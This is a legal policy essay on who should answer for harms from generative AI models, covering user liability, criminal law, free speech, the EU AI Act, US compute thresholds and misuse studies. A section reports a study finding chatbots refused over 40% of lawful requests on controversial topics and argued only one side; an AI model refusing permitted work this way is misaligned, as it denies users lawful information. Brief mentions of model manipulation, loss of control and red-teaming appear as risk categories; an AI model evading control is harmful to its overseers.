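For biological weapons, they recommend looking at every step between the idea and the attack. An attacker needs materials, equipment and skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for biological materials and license researchers. Regulators then have to check whether AI is weakening the barriers they depend on, for example by finding a route that uses uncontrolled materials.

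Rules about how people use models work best when the user is a hospital, an employer or a law firm, which answers to a regulator and has a reputation to protect. They are much less effective against an unknown individual with a grudge.

### Leaving it to existing law

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, doubts that most uses need new rules. He argues that the general law on carelessness, fraud and defective products already covers new machines, and that legislators who add special rules usually do it badly. When lifts were new, courts required their owners to take reasonable care, and legislatures then added detailed rules. New York barred women from operating lifts before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

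Dickinson expects many AI statutes to age in the same way. Legislators cannot predict where a fast-moving technology will go, the largest companies have the most influence over the rules, and outdated rules are hard to repeal.

The existing law that Dickinson wants to keep can make developers liable as well as users. A user is liable for careless use and a manufacturer for a defect. A developer could be liable for a libel that results from a defective design, or for one that it leaves in place after learning of it. If an AI system injures someone and nobody can identify the fault, he considers strict liability a viable option, although he thinks private insurance is often a more efficient way to cover such losses. He objects to new statutes, and would leave judges free to decide whether the developer or the user is liable.

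Existing law has had gaps, however. Congress did not make it a federal crime until 2025 to publish forged sexual images of adults without their consent. Before then, someone who published such an image might have broken a state law or no criminal law, depending on where they lived.

### How criminal law treats toolmakers

Criminal law generally requires a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, and the inquiry into both starts with the person operating the tool. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, finds that a user who sets out to commit a crime with generative AI is as guilty as he would be with a human accomplice. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show.

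To convict a developer as an accomplice, American prosecutors generally have to prove that it intended to help the crime succeed, not just that it knew some customers were criminals. Just Security illustrates this with two prosecutions. Employees of Backpage, a classified ads website, rewrote prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two of its executives pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx, according to the indictment, kept shipping for online pharmacies after officials warned it that the pharmacies were selling drugs without valid prescriptions. But it gave them the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

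The guide distinguishes the cases by how detailed the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and whether the company had built its business around them. An ordinary chatbot looks much more like FedEx. An app that its maker advertises for undressing classmates in photographs looks more like Backpage, even if it runs on the same model as the chatbot.

Prosecutors have shown little interest in going further. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the US Justice Department's criminal division, said that developers of neutral tools, if they have no criminal intent, should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but added that the law is neutral between technologies.

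A developer might still commit a crime of its own through recklessness. Indiana prosecutors tried this theory against Ford after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, and the jury acquitted the company. Just Security argues that a case against an AI developer would need similarly serious facts and better proof, such as evidence that the developer received repeated, credible warnings of a specific and imminent harm and chose not to adopt a feasible safeguard.

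Criminal law is hardest to apply to generative models when nobody has a guilty mind. An agent may break the law while carrying out a lawful task for a user. If the user did not want the crime and the developer did not expect it, there is no obvious defendant. Criminal law allows such gaps because it reserves punishment for people who deserve blame. A victim who needs compensation would have to seek it under civil law.

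### What lawful users stand to lose

The free-expression argument is about users who do nothing wrong. In Ramakrishnan's example about medicine doses, these users lose out when a developer that fears liability trains its model to give too little information. The US Supreme Court considered a similar incentive in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime for a bookseller to stock an obscene book, even if he did not know what was in it. The Court reasoned that booksellers would tend to sell only the books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. A developer is in a worse position because it cannot inspect answers that its model has not yet written.

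The Court objected to punishing a bookseller who did not know what he was selling, but it did not give immunity to one who did. The precedent therefore helps developers more against strict liability than against a rule that depends on what they knew.

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024), of the organisation The Future of Free Speech, compared the policies of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with international human rights standards. All six had rules on hate speech, disinformation and misinformation. No company both defined disinformation and misinformation clearly and explained the harm they might do, and none said precisely which groups its hate-speech rules protected. The hate-speech rules seemed stricter than those of social media companies, although a chatbot's answer to one person usually spreads less widely than a public post.

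They then tested the chatbots with requests on controversial subjects. They asked for the main arguments behind certain statements, such as the claim that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments. They also asked for Facebook posts supporting and opposing these statements. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the requests. They were generally willing to write for one side of an argument but not the other.

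Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt call this evidence anecdotal, and it describes the chatbots of early 2024. Other researchers have since measured over-refusal more systematically. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt's evidence also doesn't show that liability makes companies refuse more. Courts had hardly begun to consider whether developers were liable then, so the companies probably had other reasons for caution, such as fear of bad publicity. But the study shows that companies will withhold lawful speech when they see a risk in providing it, and legal liability would add another risk.

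### Whether a model's output is speech

In the United States, much depends on whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. Courts rarely uphold laws that restrict protected speech because of its content, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law on election deepfakes for this reason. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson lean towards protecting model output. A model has no rights, but they argue that its developer may have some, and that its users certainly have the right to receive information and to use the model to compose their own speech.

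The law professor Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that when a model answers a question, nobody with constitutional rights is speaking. Developers build models to produce almost any statement, including many they never thought of and would reject, so the output no more expresses a developer's views than a child's remarks express her parents'. The person who asked the question isn't speaking through the answer either. Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives some protection to activities that help people speak and listen, but he thinks courts should judge limits on those activities by a less demanding test. A government could then more easily require developers to block instructions for a biological weapon.

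Salib's argument fits a user asking a model a question better than it fits some other uses. If a woman has a model turn her own notes into a campaign leaflet, for example, she is plainly speaking, and the model is closer to a typewriter. Developers also train models to handle contested subjects in particular ways, which looks something like an editor's choice. But a developer that claims the output as its own speech would weaken any defence it has under Section 230.

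In May 2025, the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case about the teenager and the companion chatbot, declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, the part of the free-expression argument that Salib's reply affects least.

### Proposals in Washington

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. That would help a developer whose customer used its model to forge a sexual image or plan an attack, but it would do little for a developer whose model produced a false accusation in answer to an innocent question, because no third party would have broken the law.

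Proposals in Congress have combined limits on the states with new duties for developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in the House in June. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A court might well decide that this wording does not affect ordinary negligence suits, because they depend on a duty that applies to everyone.

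Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that September. But their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. These proposals do not show much agreement in Congress that users alone should answer for harms.

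### Users who cannot answer

Holding the user liable works only if someone can find him, bring him before a court and collect what he owes. Many people who misuse models are anonymous or abroad. A foreign government that runs a disinformation campaign will not hand over its staff, and a teenager who forges nude images of a classmate probably has no money. Most individuals could not pay the damages for even one serious injury.

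Defenders of the view can answer that this is true of every tool, and that governments can compensate victims from public funds. This is a good reply to anyone who would make developers pay merely because they have money, but it is less convincing when the developer could have prevented the harm cheaply.

Finding the user may also depend on the developer, because a system that relied on punishing users would need the companies that host models to keep records of requests and give them to investigators. Record-keeping conflicts with the free-expression argument, since people may not ask about an illness, a crime or their own government if they think someone will read the question later. Anyone who wants to catch bad users and leave good ones alone has to decide how much monitoring to accept.

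The view is least useful when no user meant harm, as when a model makes up a crime and attributes it to a politician, or gives a lawyer a made-up precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor confine their argument mainly to misuse. They agree that it makes sense to study the model itself for harm from relying on a flawed model's legal or medical advice.

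## The view that developers should answer for set harms under rules written in advance

Courts usually decide who is responsible for a harm after somebody has suffered it. Some lawyers and campaigners want legislators to name the most serious harms and tell developers what to do about them before they release a model. A developer can't list every use of a general model, but it can test whether the model helps people make nerve agents. A government can require that test without predicting who would seek such help or why. Fire regulations similarly require hotel owners to fit alarms and keep exits clear, even though nobody can foresee every cause of a fire.

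Rules written in advance avoid some of the difficulties of a lawsuit. A regulator does not have to wait for a victim or prove that a missing test caused a particular death. The developer learns its duties while it is planning the model, instead of guessing what a jury will later think reasonable. A duty to test also addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from looking for risks. Where a duty depends on how people use the model, the rules can assign it to the companies that know about that use.

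### Kolt on rare, very large harms

The legal scholar Kolt, in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), explains why such rules should cover disasters in particular. The writer Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" to mean an extreme event that people fail to predict and then find easy to explain. Kolt thinks AI could cause one through a flaw in a model that many products share, through misuse, or through gradual damage to political institutions. He doubts that the market will prevent this, because AI companies are racing each other and do not pay for harm that falls on society at large.

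Acting early can be cheaper than repairing harm later, and it keeps other options open. But Kolt's main reason for acting early is that money cannot make up for some losses. He imagines attackers who exploit a flaw in AI systems that control aviation, carry out an attack on the scale of 9/11 and set off a war.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply here because it requires probabilities. Suppose a testing rule costs $10 billion in lost benefits and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The rule is worth having if the chance of the catastrophe without it is more than 1%. If nobody knows whether the chance is 5% or 0.01%, the analysis can't show whether the rule is worth having. Kolt would then turn to the maximin principle, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has examined in detail, and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of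 $10 billion with the rule and $1 trillion without it, so maximin supports adopting the rule.

Sunstein considers maximin a poor guide to most policy and reserves it for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. Maximin also supports the rule only if the rule would prevent the catastrophe. If a company in another country can release an equally dangerous model, the worst outcome with the rule is the catastrophe plus the rule's $10 billion cost, so maximin favours doing nothing. Kolt acknowledges that regulation can backfire, for instance by slowing work on tools that make AI safer.

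A list of harms may not protect well against events that nobody predicts. To deal with such events, Kolt proposes using several kinds of regulation that are unlikely to fail together, and continuing to test them. For example, regulators could pay outsiders to find flaws in AI systems, then plant a few flaws to see whether anyone reports them.

### The dispute over who carries the burden in Europe

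The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, did not mention general models. It sorted systems by their intended purpose, which a general model lacks. A company that adapted a general model to a high-risk purpose would have taken on all the provider's duties. National governments later proposed some duties for developers, but exempted those whose instructions excluded high-risk uses. Kolt objected that this would let developers avoid responsibility through the wording of a manual.

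The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) argued that developers were best placed to estimate foreseeable uses and misuses, but conceded that developers could not foresee them all. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, wanted an outside body to assess general models before release, which would leave less of the work to hundreds of smaller companies.

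Mozilla's late-2022 brief *Artificial Intelligence Act* uses an example to explain why neither a model's developer nor the organisation using it can carry every duty. An employer fine-tunes a commercial text model to summarise job applicants' writing samples, a high-risk use. The employer cannot document the model's training data because it has never seen them. The developer cannot test the effect on applicants because it does not know exactly how the employer will use the model. Mozilla proposed making the developer responsible for risks in design and training, and the employer responsible for realistic testing and human oversight. It proposed exempting open-source developers that did not sell a service, if they published the information that others needed.

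Muller (2023), in *General Purpose AI*, a brief for the Dutch organisation ALLAI, proposed applying the draft's full high-risk standard to any general model with a reasonably foreseeable high-risk use. She accepted that the standard would then also cover the same model's harmless uses. She found that developers could meet all but a few of the draft's requirements for high-risk systems. Only the developer could build in some of what was required, such as the ability to keep logs.

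### What the EU AI Act requires

The final Act, adopted in 2024, is closer to Mozilla's division of duties than to Muller's single standard. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much computing.

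Article 53 requires the developer of every such model to keep technical documentation for regulators and to explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. The developer must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. None of these duties requires a developer to stop its model from inventing a crime or explaining how to make a bomb.

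Duties to reduce harm begin when a model poses "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower figure. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would pass the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing it.

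Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to test it, including by red-teaming, and to assess and mitigate its risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

These duties are broad, so experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to specify what they require. A developer that signs the Code lists the systemic risks its model might pose and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm. It then tests the model, estimates the risks and compares them with limits it has already set. If a risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose the limits themselves, though setting them early makes it harder to relax them just before a release. Signing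 is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's duties.

The Act also places duties on providers of AI systems, the companies that build a model into a product, and on "deployers", the organisations that use the product in their work, such as hospitals. If the product's purpose is high-risk, the provider must manage the risks and put the system through a conformity assessment, and the deployer must follow the instructions, arrange human oversight and keep logs for at least six months (Teichmann 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*). A company that modifies a general model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is very large. Private individuals are not deployers, so the Act places no such duties on a man who forges a sexual image at home.

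Teichmann justifies the division by asking who controls a system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits and who can act. He thinks control explains the lighter duties for open-source models, since their developers cannot supervise later use. On its own, that principle would reward a company for giving up control. The Act avoids this for the most powerful models by applying the full duties to them even when they are open-source.

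Parts of the scheme are not yet in force. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as Gao (2026) reported for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Developers' duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

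Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. An open letter described in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) objects that the most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. That may take a while, as the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

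### American thresholds

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and many applications, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

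The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, used this definition in draft guidance on misuse in 2024. It advised developers to anticipate misuse, measure the risk, guard against model theft, and release a model only once they could manage the risk. After release, it advised them to watch for misuse and publish what they had done. NIST issued a second draft in January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the order. Developers were never legally required to follow the guidance.

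In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues found the definition hard to apply. They estimated that at least 180 released models had tens of billions of parameters, although few if any seemed seriously dangerous at the time. They suggested that NIST name some clear cases, such as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and exclude models that only make images. That exclusion would have left out many of the tools people use to forge sexual images.

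California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers above this threshold must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, through one of a few listed routes such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

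New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans but sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The House proposal to suspend state laws on model development for three years could stop both states from enforcing their laws.

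One of Kolt's examples supports Wang and colleagues' doubts that computing power is a good measure of danger. Researchers adapted a drug-discovery model, which generated designs for 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. The model was small and specialised, so none of these thresholds would have covered it. But developers know roughly how much computing power a training run will need before it starts, while they can learn what the model can do only by testing it. Expected computing power is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must test, as long as developers' further duties depend on the results.

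### Harms below the line

Four of the five kinds of use normally cannot meet California's definition of a catastrophe. Invented court cases, false accusations and forged sexual images do not kill people or destroy property. Election disinformation could fall outside the definition even if it changed who governs a country. Bomb-making instructions, the fifth kind, are mostly not covered either, because the listed weapons do not include ordinary explosives and the law excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

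The EU's rules go further. The Code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which could include a disinformation campaign. The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote, and tools that help judges, as high-risk. It does not class an ordinary lawyer's drafting tool this way, so a law firm gains little beyond the documentation that the developer gives the tool's maker. Defaming one person would not count as a systemic risk, because such a risk must be able to spread "at scale". A model that libelled thousands of people might qualify, since CSET notes that developers must treat a tendency to hallucinate as a possible source of risk.

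Sexual images caused the sharpest dispute. In March 2025 the third draft of the Code made it optional for developers to consider child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and other groups protested in a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They answered three arguments for the change:

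- The draft followed safety frameworks that companies already used. The groups replied that only one of these made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child abuse images.
- Makers of finished products could deal with such risks better. The groups replied that the risks also depend on how a developer trains a model, and that the Act gives duties to both.
- A systemic risk had to arise from the most advanced capabilities. The groups replied that a model's reach could also make a risk systemic, and that legislators who had negotiated the Act agreed.

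The Act's wording partly supports both sides on the last point. It describes systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general models, which supports the drafters, because even a fairly weak model can make a fake nude from a photograph. It also mentions reach and fundamental rights, which supports the critics. The final Code moved partly towards the critics' position. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that developers must now consider risks to fundamental rights when they draw up their lists of risks. But sexual images are still not among the four risks that every developer must assess.

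People who favour thresholds can reply that they never meant them to cover every harm. Advance rules matter most for harms that courts cannot compensate, such as a biological attack on a city, rather than for those they can, such as the defamation of one politician. Legislators can also single out a smaller harm, as the EU did with a ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent, in force since 2 December 2026. The first reply is persuasive only if ordinary law protects people whose harms fall below the threshold, and the gaps in Europe's product liability rules show that it does not always do so.

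Advance rules can also help some individual victims in court. Muller expected a proposed AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove causation against a company that had broken the AI Act, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive still lets a court presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage the victim suffered. This might help someone injured in an attack if the developer had skipped a required test. The directive does not cover damage to reputation, so it would not help a defamed politician.

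## Can developers foresee the harmful uses?

When a developer finishes training a model, it may know that somebody will use the model to forge a sexual image of a colleague, even though it cannot know who will do this, when, or to whom. Anyone who wants to hold developers responsible, in court or under rules written in advance, relies on this difference between a kind of harm and one instance of it. If the kinds are few and familiar, a developer can prepare for them.

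There is some reason to think the harmful uses are already familiar. In 2018, before most people had heard of generative AI, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by 26 researchers, warned of synthetic speech that imitates real people, personalised phishing, and fabricated videos of political leaders making inflammatory remarks.

### What people have done with the models

Five years later people were doing all of these things. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. They used a private monitoring tool that gathers material from social media, blogs and news sites, then searched by hand for articles that combined words such as "deepfake" or "misuse" with the names of models. They had 191 cases after removing duplicates and irrelevant reports.

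Two of the researchers read each report separately, noted the tactics involved, and settled disagreements by discussion. Where the report allowed it, they also recorded the person's goal, though they admit this was sometimes an educated guess. They counted only deliberate misuse, so their data leave out lawyers who trusted court cases a chatbot had invented and politicians a chatbot accused by mistake.

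The table lists some of the goals and the tactics people used most often for each. One case could involve several tactics, and the percentages are shares of 249 tactic-goal pairings.

| Goal | Share | Most frequent tactics (number of times) |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing public opinion | 27% | Impersonating a real person (20), fabricating evidence (14) |
| Making money | 21% | Mass-producing content (14), sexual images of adults without consent (11) |
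| Scams and fraud | 18% | Impersonating a real person (22), mass-producing content (7) |
| Research into a model's weaknesses | 15% | Manipulating a model's instructions (11) |
| Harassment | 6% | Sexual images of adults without consent (8), sexual images of children (4) |
| Terrorism and extremism | 2% | Fake accounts (3), mass-producing content (1) |

In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used the model's capabilities without attacking the model itself. Marchal and colleagues found only two attacks on a model outside research. Many of the tactics are also older than generative AI, which has mainly made them cheaper and more convincing. Scammers have long impersonated colleagues to get money, for example, and in one case they used generative AI to imitate several of an employee's colleagues on a video call, after which he sent them $25 million.

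A few cases were stranger. Harassers cloned the voices of voice actors and used the clones to read out the actors' home addresses. Activists recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press Congress for gun control, and this probably broke no developer's rules.

Press reports are a much better guide to which kinds of misuse occur than to how often they occur. Journalists prefer striking stories, so they may never report a forged image that circulates in one school. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice may not realise that it was cloned. Companies can keep the misuse they detect to themselves, which is why Marchal and colleagues want a system for pooling anonymised reports, like the one American aviation uses. None of their ten tactics for exploiting a model's abilities covers getting instructions for a weapon, so the absence of bombs from the table is little evidence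 that nobody has used a model to help make one.

Newer counts have the same weakness. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* lists 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before, based on the public AI Incident Database. But the database covers all types of AI, including self-driving cars, and depends heavily on news stories, so some of the increase may come from journalists paying more attention.

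### Uses that developers have already forbidden

Developers' own documents are better evidence of what they expected. Most large developers publish an acceptable use policy, which is part of their contract with users and lets them suspend anyone who breaks it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) reviewed the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 different forbidden uses. Of the 30 policies, 26 banned disinformation or misinformation, 21 banned content that harms children, and seven banned content about weapons. Five developers, including OpenAI and Google, restricted legal and financial advice. Some policies banned defamation or sexual content. Together, the policies named something close to each of the five kinds of use, though few covered all five.

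*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) combines the risks listed in 16 policies from nine developers with those in eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. It sorts them into four broad categories, which are divided into 16 narrower ones, then 45, and finally 314 specific risks. No engineer could test a model thoroughly for all 314, but a list of 45 is short enough for a company to work through before a release.

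A long list of banned uses does not prove that the developer was careful or that every use on it is harmful. Chinese policies forbid "subverting state power", which can mean criticising the government. More of the policies Klyman studied named disinformation than child abuse, and he suspects that some developers worry more about politics and their reputation than about harm. Developers of open-weight models banned slightly more uses on average (24.5) than developers of closed models (20). One of his explanations is that a developer gives up little by banning a use when it cannot enforce the ban.

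The lists are also weakest on the newest technology. In 2024, before agents became common, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* grouped the company policies into 13 sets and found that only six dealt with AI that operates other systems unsafely on its own.

Suppose a developer forbids sexual images of real people, a user makes one anyway, and the woman in it sues the developer. The developer can hardly claim in court that nobody would have expected this. Its list of forbidden uses may also count against competitors, because the legal test is what a reasonable developer would have expected. For example, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi listed six forbidden uses in its policy, but it could have read the 69 listed in Anthropic's.

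The ban helps her prove only that the harm was foreseeable, and she must still prove carelessness and causation. The developer may reply that the ban was a precaution, but it was a weak one. Klyman thinks such policies can restrain companies, which fear lawsuits, but are unlikely to change what most individuals do. Under American product liability law, a warning likewise does not substitute for a reasonably safe design.

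A developer also cannot use its policy to pass any responsibility it has to the victim on to the user. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires users to cover any claims against Meta that arise from their use. The woman in the image never agreed to those terms, so if she has a claim against Meta, she can still bring it.

A court should be careful about treating a developer's policy as proof that it foresaw a harm. All 30 policies forbid anything illegal, and if such a general ban proved foresight, every crime would be foreseeable. Specific bans are better evidence, but using them against developers would encourage lawyers to recommend shorter lists. American courts face a similar problem with safety measures adopted after an accident, which federal rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using to prove that the defendant had been careless. Those rules don't protect a ban that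 the developer adopted before the harm.

### How common each use is

To decide how much to spend on preventing a harm, a developer must know how likely the harm is, not only that it will happen to someone. Learned Hand's comparison of costs depends on that probability, so the developer needs a rough idea of how many people use its model for each purpose.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest studies, used software to sort messages by topic. The sample was 1.58 million randomly drawn messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study. About 28% were requests for practical guidance, 28% for help with writing and 21% for information. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026. Using these data, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports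 that practical advice is still at 28%, while help with programming has fallen to 4.6%.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which is independent of the developers, covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026 that 65,689 American adults agreed to share. A language model assigned each conversation one main subject from a list of 28, based on the person's side of the conversation. The share about health depended heavily on how the team counted. Health was the most common main subject, at 10%, but the share rose to 22% when the team used a classifier to count every conversation about health, including emotional support.

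Rutgers University also provides the closest available figure for legal work. Politics, government or law came up in 7.8% of conversations, and 53% of those, or about 4% of all conversations, concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Because this figure includes people asking about tax or benefits, it is a poor guide to how often lawyers use a model to draft documents for clients. Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations with its chatbot Claude by what they produce, and 15% produced a document or report. This category presumably includes contracts, along with many school essays and business plans.

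Harmful use is harder still to count, because these categories describe the topic or the product, not the purpose. A blackmailer's letter would count as writing. *ShareChat* (2025) used software to detect toxic language in about 104,000 conversations with five chatbots. Depending on the method, between 6.8% and 9.7% contained toxic text from the user. These figures measure rude, obscene or threatening language, which people might mistake for misuse. They can include a user who swears while asking about a tax return and miss one who politely asks for a forged nude.

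Better software might not solve this soon. A separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), measured how well automatic labels matched those of human readers, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The software scored 0.82 at sorting conversations by broad purpose, such as work or coursework, but only 0.55 at judging whether the person was asking for information, wanted something done, or was expressing a feeling. Detecting a wish to deceive or injure someone is likely to be harder.

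Data from developers also have gaps. OpenAI's figures cover only individual accounts, not the company accounts that many law firms use. The sample for the 2025 study also left out deleted conversations, people who had opted out of sharing their data for training, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of the economy, but they remove many of the people most relevant to misuse. The Rutgers panel has a similar problem, because few people planning a crime would volunteer to share their conversations.

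Harmful requests can also be numerous even if they make up a small percentage of messages. In June 2025 people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day. If one in 10,000 asked for something harmful, that would be 260,000 a day. A random sample of 1.58 million messages would then contain only about 158 such requests, spread over every kind of harm.

Use also changes quickly. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude's website fell from 24% of its use in late 2025 to 19% three months later. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed individual users and found that they began with a narrow set of subjects and gradually moved on to more sensitive ones, such as their mental health. A new feature can change use faster. After OpenAI released an image generator in April 2026, the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%. Harmful uses can spread just as fast,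 as they did when people used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of strangers. Developers choose when to release a feature and can monitor its use from the first hour.

### Rane's paradox

Developers are in the best position to see what their models do and how people use them. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that they also have the least reason to look. She first explains why the law relies on foreseeability. People can usually predict how others will behave because they have similar bodies and upbringings and share much of their common sense, so the law can expect them to think about consequences before they act.

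Rane thinks this doesn't hold for AI. A model sounds like a sensible person, so its users assume that it understands the world as a person does, but its mistakes can be unlike a person's. In one experiment, a program that seemed good at recognising wolves had learned to recognise snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow. When Anthropic let Claude run a small office shop, Claude stocked cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, among the snacks. Ordinary users can't be expected to foresee such mistakes. The developer could discover many of them by testing, but it gains little from testing thoroughly, and it has a reason to keep quiet while its competitors do.

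Ramakrishnan's worry about incriminating documents leads to a similar conclusion, but Rane proposes a different remedy. She wants courts to presume that AI behaves unpredictably and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could overcome these presumptions by publishing thorough tests, letting outsiders repeat them, and reviewing new uses of a model that it has already tested. Doing so would give it more protection in court, while a developer that had not looked for problems would be fully exposed to liability.

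Part of Rane's evidence is wrong. She writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publicly reveal any testing of how their models could go wrong. In 2023, OpenAI described how more than 50 outside experts had tested GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour. In 2022, Anthropic released almost 39,000 attempts by hired testers to make its models misbehave. Marchal and her colleagues all worked for Google or its charitable arm when they published their study of misuse. The European and Californian rules on the largest models also require developers to assess and disclose some risks.

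A narrower version of the paradox remains. The developer still chooses most of the tests, decides when to stop, and controls much of what the public sees. Klyman found that developers rarely explain how they enforce their policies, so outsiders cannot tell how often people break them. The new legal duties mostly concern catastrophes, so a company that would rather not know how often its model generates libel, or how easily users can make fake nude images of real people with it, is under much less pressure to find out.

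Negligence law already limits how far a company can avoid liability by not investigating its product's risks, because negligence depends on what the defendant should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, an American appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and to a duty to test their products. Weil objected, however, that a victim may struggle to prove what a test would have found if the company never ran it.

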